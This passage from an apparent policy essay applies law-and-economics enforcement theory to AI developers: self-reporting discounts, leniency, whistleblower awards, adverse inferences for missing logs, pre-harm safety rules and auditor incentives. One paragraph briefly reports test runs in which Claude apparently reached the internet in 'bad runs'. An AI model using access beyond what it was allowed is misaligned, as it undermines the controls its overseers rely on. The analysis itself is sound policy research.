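Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) proposes charging offenders who report themselves the penalty they would otherwise expect to pay. A company that faces a 10% chance of losing 100 million euros would pay 10 million if it reported itself, or slightly less to make reporting the better choice. Like Innes's discount, this deters the company about as much as before, but it also removes the company's risk and saves the authority the money it would spend on detecting the offence.

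The savings from self-reporting depend on how the authority looks for offenders. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies do harm, and the authority inspects 10% of companies, which takes 100 inspections at 200,000 euros each. If the 100 offenders report themselves, it can inspect 10% of the remaining 900, which takes 90 inspections and saves 2 million euros. It cannot stop inspecting companies that don't report, because offenders would then have no reason to report. The savings are larger when the authority knows about a harm but not who did it, since a confession ends the search. They are close to zero for traffic police, who need the same number of officers at the roadside even if some drivers confess to speeding.

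Self-reporting also means more payments to process. In the example, the authority collects 100 payments of 10 million instead of 10 of 100 million. If collecting each one costs more than about 22,000 euros, the added expense exceeds what the authority saved on inspections.

If every guilty company reports, any company that inspectors later find guilty is innocent. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the 90 inspections would lead to about two innocent companies a year paying 100 million each. These mistakes would happen without the scheme too, and Kaplow and Shavell find that errors increase its relative advantage. Errors weaken deterrence, so the authority has to inspect more to compensate, which makes each inspection avoided through a report more valuable.

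Kaplow and Shavell's model with several kinds of harm partly addresses Sanchirico's worry that companies will report small violations to distract from large ones. In the model, the authority most often inspects companies that report nothing, less often inspects those that report minor harms, and never inspects those that report the worst harms. A company that admits to a minor violation therefore still risks an inspection that uncovers a major one.

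Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why many offenders still stay silent. Discounts are often small even when punishment is far from certain. Some offenders underestimate the chance of punishment or don't know they have broken a rule. Others know that the authority is unlikely to catch them in particular, so a discount set for the average company is too small to make them come forward.

Self-reporting does not get around the penalty ceiling either. If the company can pay at most 50 million euros, its expected penalty at a 10% detection rate is 5 million. It will not report itself if the penalty for doing so is higher than that, so it pays for only half of the harm.

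For AI developers, the larger gap is that the scheme rewards them for reporting but not for searching their logs. A developer that never searches expects to pay the same 10 million as one that searches and reports, and it saves the cost of the search. An authority could offer a larger discount to cover that cost, but this would weaken deterrence.

### Leniency and whistleblower awards

The members of a cartel all know about the offence, and competition authorities use this to set them against each other. The European Commission's leniency notice of 2006 offers full immunity from fines to the first member that supplies enough evidence, and reductions of up to 50% to later ones.

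Suppose two cartel members each face a fine of 100 million euros and a detection rate of 10%. If they trust each other, silence costs each an expected 10 million. If one of them thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will report first, silence costs it an expected 37 million. Leniency works mainly by creating this distrust, so it can break up a cartel that inspectors would never have found.

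Leniency lets one guilty firm avoid the fine. If every detected case starts with a report, and the two members are equally likely to report first, each member's average fine after detection is 50 million instead of 100 million. Leniency then has to raise the detection rate to 20% to keep the expected fine at 10 million. At 15%, the expected fine falls to 7.5 million, and the programme has made cartels cheaper. Jensen and colleagues showed that members may also respond by spending more on secrecy. Immunity from fines is also less attractive to a firm that still expects its customers to sue for damages.

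An AI developer that hides a harm alone has no accomplice who might report it. But the companies that build a system, operate it and rent out the computers it runs on may each hold part of the evidence. If more than one of them were liable for hiding a harm, leniency for the first to report could give each a reason to come forward before the others.

Employees are the more obvious source of information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Like the fine, the award is a transfer, so it costs society little directly. The main social costs are the work of sorting good tips from bad ones and the losses informants suffer by coming forward.

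Those losses can easily exceed the award. Suppose an engineer knows about a harm that carries a fine of 20 million euros. If the award is 20% of the fine and her tip has a 50% chance of leading to a fine, her expected award is 2 million. If speaking up would lose her 3 million in future earnings, she stays silent. With a fine of 100 million, her expected award would be 10 million, so a larger penalty can itself raise the detection rate. But if tips raised p from 10% to 50%, the right fine would fall from 100 million to 20 million, and once the authority lowered it, the engineer's award would no longer be enough. The authority needs a fine that is correct for the number of tips it attracts, which is the same circular problem that Hylton and Miceli found with lawsuits. The authority could avoid this problem by paying awards that don't depend on the fine.

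In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell warn against offering rewards to everyone, because too many people may then search for the same violators. This is a reason to limit rewards to people who already know about a violation. Rewards can also tempt informants to wait until the harm has grown and the fine has grown with it. Companies may respond by telling fewer employees what they are doing, and rewards don't help with a harm that nobody inside the company has noticed. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers from retaliation when they report serious dangers, but it doesn't give them a share of any penalty.

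### Making missing records count against the company

A law can require companies to keep records and require courts to assume that any missing records would have counted against them. This assumption, called an adverse inference, raises the chance of proving a case but does not change the other components of the detection rate.

In the earlier four-link example, regulators prove 80% of the cases they pursue, and p is 10%. If the company deletes its logs and the chance of proof falls to 20%, p falls to 2.5%. An adverse inference that settled every such case against the company would raise p to 12.5%, so the company would no longer gain by deleting them. But seven in eight harms would still go unpunished, because they went unnoticed, weren't traced or never led to a lawsuit.

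The inference a court draws from missing logs also has to be severe enough to deter companies from deleting them. If the court assumes a harm of 10 million euros when the logs would have proved 50 million, the company is still better off deleting them. If the court always assumes 50 million, a company that lost its logs in a technical failure may pay for harm it didn't cause. Storing logs also costs money, and an AI system's logs can contain users' private conversations, which a thief could steal.

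A regulator can instead fine a company for the missing logs themselves, an offence whose detection rate is roughly the inspection rate. Sanchirico's proposals for making concealment less productive are also meant to raise the probability of detection.

### Enforcing safety rules before anything goes wrong

An authority can penalize risky conduct before it causes harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm, so the expected harm from using it is $1 million. If detection is certain, the authority can charge the company $10 million after a rupture or $1 million for using the tank, and either penalty gives it the right incentive.

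The smaller penalty has a large advantage when the owner's assets are limited. Suppose he has $5 million, and the authority would detect half of all ruptures if it penalized ruptures, or half of all substandard tanks if it penalized those. He could not pay the $20 million penalty needed for a rupture, but he could pay the $2 million needed for a substandard tank. The smaller penalty also exposes him to less risk.

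Whether it is better to penalize a dangerous act or the harm it causes depends on what the authority can detect and estimate. Polinsky and Shavell note that inspecting an oil tanker may be easier than detecting a leak at sea, but catching a driver who crashed is easier than catching one who drove too fast. The expected harm from a dangerous act can also be much harder to estimate than the harm from an accident that has already happened.

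The incidents of 2026 suggest that some AI hazards are easier to detect than the harms they cause. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. If a rule had required developers to cut off internet access during such tests, an inspector could have found a violation in any of the 141,006 runs without working out what the agent did. Because violations would have been easier to detect, the penalty for each could have been small.

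But a rule helps only if it requires the right precaution. Many of those 141,006 runs may have needed internet access for good reasons, and a ban would have made the tests less useful. A developer can also comply with every rule and still release a dangerous system. Weil's case for liability is strongest here, because liability gives the developer a reason to look for precautions the rules don't require.

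### Inspecting AI developers in late 2026

The European Union has the most explicit inspection powers. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, with access to the source code if necessary. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. It can also fine a provider that refuses access, within the Act's usual limits, and it will always know when a provider has refused.

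The Commission may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies. It does so in response to suspicion rather than at random, so these evaluations cannot show how many violations go unnoticed at providers that nobody suspects. Testing a model also shows what it can do now, which may be weak evidence of the harm it did last year.

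Under a standing audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois, audits can take place before anyone suspects a violation. How much they raise the detection rate depends on what the auditors examine. If auditors read a sample of logs from ordinary use, they may find harms that nobody has reported. If they only check that the developer has a written safety plan and follows it, they detect breaches of the plan. A developer that knows the date of an audit can also prepare for it, so inspecting at random times would make detection more likely.

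Evaluators who work inside a company could see more than either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to the idea. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match the commitment.

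In the four-link example, suppose embedded evaluators raise the chance that somebody notices a harm from 50% to 90%, and make attribution certain because they know whose system caused it. If the other links stay the same, p rises from 10% to 36%, and the right penalty for a harm of 10 million euros falls from 100 million to 28 million. A developer that does little harm might welcome evaluators in exchange for the lower penalty. But this calculation assumes that the evaluators are allowed to tell the authorities what they find. If they report only to the company, they may prevent some harms, but the chance that a harm ends in a penalty doesn't change.

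The commitments are promises, so a company could also withdraw them if the evaluators find something expensive. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September has the same weakness. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor's discovery leads to a penalty only if the company has also broken a binding law. Companies with a lot to hide also have the least reason to sign or to choose a demanding auditor.

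Auditors need incentives of their own. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), an early proposal for such incentives in AI, models a market in which every AI company must hire a private regulator and the government sets the regulators' targets. In the model, good regulators spend more on inspection and detect unsafe companies more often, and companies see their regulator's effort before deciding how safely to work.

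Bova and colleagues warn that paying regulators for each unsafe company they catch undermines itself. If a regulator invests in good inspection, companies notice and behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. It then has no reason to keep investing, and once it stops, companies can behave unsafely again without being caught. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected, so that a regulator whose inspections deter everyone still gets paid.

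The payment shouldn't be too generous, because strict regulators can also slow down companies whose work carries little risk. Regulators can fail too, so Bova and colleagues want a government that can monitor the market closely and catch those failures. Suppose good inspection costs a regulator 1 million euros more per company than poor inspection, and poor inspection always misses unsafe behaviour. If the government discovers one in five of those misses, a careless regulator loses only a fifth of its payment on average, so the payment has to exceed 5 million euros before good inspection is worth the cost. We again divide by a detection rate, here the rate at which the government catches careless regulators.
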